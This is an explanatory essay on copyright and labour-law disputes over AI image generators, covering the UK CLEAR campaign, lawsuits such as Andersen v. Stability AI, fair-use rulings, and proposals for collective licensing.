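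In Britain, five organisations are campaigning for new law with their January 2026 report, *Brave New World?*. Digital Camera World lists their demands under the acronym CLEAR: consent before training, licensing instead of scraping, ethical use of training data, accountability for what developers have used, and remuneration. The report has no legal force, but the organisations also offer the principles as a guide for contracts, which publishers could adopt without waiting for Parliament.

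Ninety-four per cent of the photographers surveyed also wanted a "personality right" over their name, likeness and distinctive creative identity. Tim Flach, the Association of Photographers' president, found that a prompt containing his name and the word "tiger" produced a picture similar to his own. Copyright protects particular pictures but not a style, so it may not help him unless the generated picture is close enough to one of his photographs.

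The campaign's economic case is weaker than it sounds. Digital Camera World reports that the creative industries are almost 30 times larger than Britain's AI sector. That is true of jobs (2.4 million against 86,000), but in money they are about 11 times larger (£124.6 billion against £11.8 billion). Neither ratio measures how much of the creative industries' income is at risk.

### The artists' lawsuit

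In January 2023 three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), Midjourney and DeviantArt. They later added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* describes their claim that the companies infringed copyright by using the artists' work without consent and generating pictures "in the style" of the artists. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023 but let the artists revise them.

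In August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. One of the artists' theories is that a model contains their pictures in some form, so distributing the model distributes their work. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, Orrick found this plausible but said it depended on whether the protected works were in the systems.

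AI companies can point out that a model keeps very little of each picture. Doctorow estimates that Midjourney retains about one byte per training image. That is about 0.0003 per cent of a typical 300-kilobyte picture, though the percentage he gives is a hundred times smaller. This average can mislead, because models memorise pictures that occur many times in the data. Doctorow's example is the Getty Images watermark, which a generator may reproduce whole. A much-copied cartoon is more likely to be memorised than a book cover that appeared once.

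The case now awaits expert evidence. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Orrick granted the artists' request for more time, over Stability AI's opposition. He wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays. On 29 September 2027 he will hear arguments about whether the artists can represent a larger class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date. All four companies face copyright claims, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law.

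Larger rights holders are suing too, including Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal, which have sued Midjourney (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Getty's American case against Stability AI is set for trial in January 2028, according to *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). EVOX, a photography company, is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 pictures of cars. The defendants argue that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).

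### Fair use and the market for the original

Fair use allows people to copy without permission in some circumstances. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. The last factor matters because copyright is meant to let authors earn money from their work, which is harder when a copy takes their customers, but people disagree about which losses count.

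| Kind of harm | Example | How American judges have treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution by a copy | A generator reproduces an illustrator's fox cover and a buyer uses that instead | They generally accept that this counts |
| Lost licence fees for training | The developer would otherwise have paid her for permission | Judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta rejected it, and the trial judge in Thomson Reuters v. Ross accepted it |
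| Dilution of the market | The generated foxes copy none of hers, but there are so many that she sells fewer | The judge in the Anthropic case rejected it, and the judge in the Meta case accepted it in principle |

Both the Anthropic and Meta cases were about books. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that the judge in the Meta case ruled against the authors because they had not shown dilution, but outlined how other authors could try to prove it. Measurements of crowding out could therefore become evidence in court. The stock library study, in which sales of human-made images fell by about a third, is much closer to what that judge wanted than a survey of how many artists say they have lost work.

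Artists would still have to show that the copying caused the loss. Developers could argue that a generator trained only on licensed pictures would have flooded the library just as badly, so using an illustrator's fox pictures without permission made no difference to her. She could reply that nobody would have built such a good generator so soon without scraping. Whether the copying caused her loss depends on how much worse a fully licensed generator would have been in 2022, which is hard to establish.

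In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the start-up Ross could not rely on fair use after using material from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeals ruling on fair use in AI training. The court stressed that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a similar purpose.

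Madigan's article for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, is titled *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The ruling helps artists who can show that generated pictures compete with theirs. But it does not bind the California court hearing their case, and Ross's tool found existing court decisions rather than generating new work.

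### Copyright or labour law

Campaigners for stronger copyright expect artists' pay to rise if artists win in court, or if Parliament or Congress requires developers to get permission to train on their work. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, calls copyright "the mechanism that allows creators to earn a living" in the foreword to *Brave New World?*. Illustrators have a particular reason to agree, because they usually keep their copyright and license it, so a right over training would belong to them. Freelancers who can't strike could at least refuse to let developers use their work.

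Copyright claims can also bring large payments. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that in July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors, roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. However, the settlement covered pirated copies of the books. The judge had accepted the training itself as fair use, so the amount does not show what permission to train would cost.

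Doctorow thinks training is legal, and that a new right to forbid it would end up with publishers and studios, which would demand it in their contracts. His main example is music sampling. Early hip-hop artists took samples without asking, and many of the musicians they sampled were poor and rightly angry. Today a musician usually needs a licence, but the fee, about $500 a sample, typically goes to a record label. He also says American copyright has grown stronger for 40 years while creative workers' pay has fallen. He warns that a broad ban on scraping could harm search engines, archives and research.

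The sampling example fits salaried designers better than illustrators who license their work. Salaried designers sign their work over to employers, as the sampled musicians had signed their recordings over to labels. An illustrator who licensed a cover for a British hardback still holds the other rights, though a powerful publisher could make her grant training rights in her next contract. The 40-year trend is weaker evidence, because pay might have fallen even further without stronger copyright.

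Doctorow would rather change labour law so that creative workers could bargain with a whole industry, alongside cashiers and truck drivers who want the same right. This would directly address the speed of work, the use of generated briefs and the fee for repairs, none of which a training right covers. Like a training right, it would need a new law, and it would help freelance illustrators only if that law let them bargain as employees do.

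Payment for training is likely to be small for any one artist. If a developer paid $100 million for two billion pictures, each picture would earn five cents, and an illustrator with 400 pictures online would get $20. She could refuse, but the developer would still have nearly two billion pictures. A right to refuse therefore protects her more from commercial imitation of her style than from losing work to a generator when a publisher would accept any picture of a fox. Photographers with large, specialised collections, such as EVOX's photographs of cars, could probably charge much more per picture.

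The two sides are closer on collective licensing, in which an organisation collects fees from users and shares them among artists. Doctorow favours it if artists can't sign the payments away, and the British organisations want licences worked out with the relevant unions. Setting the terms would still be difficult because artists want different things. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein examined survey answers from 252 American artists, mostly painters and photographers, and found 137 different combinations of views. The most common, shared by only 18 people, was that AI is a threat but also useful, that developers should disclose what they train on, and that artists should own the results. All 18 would let their work be used for training without payment.
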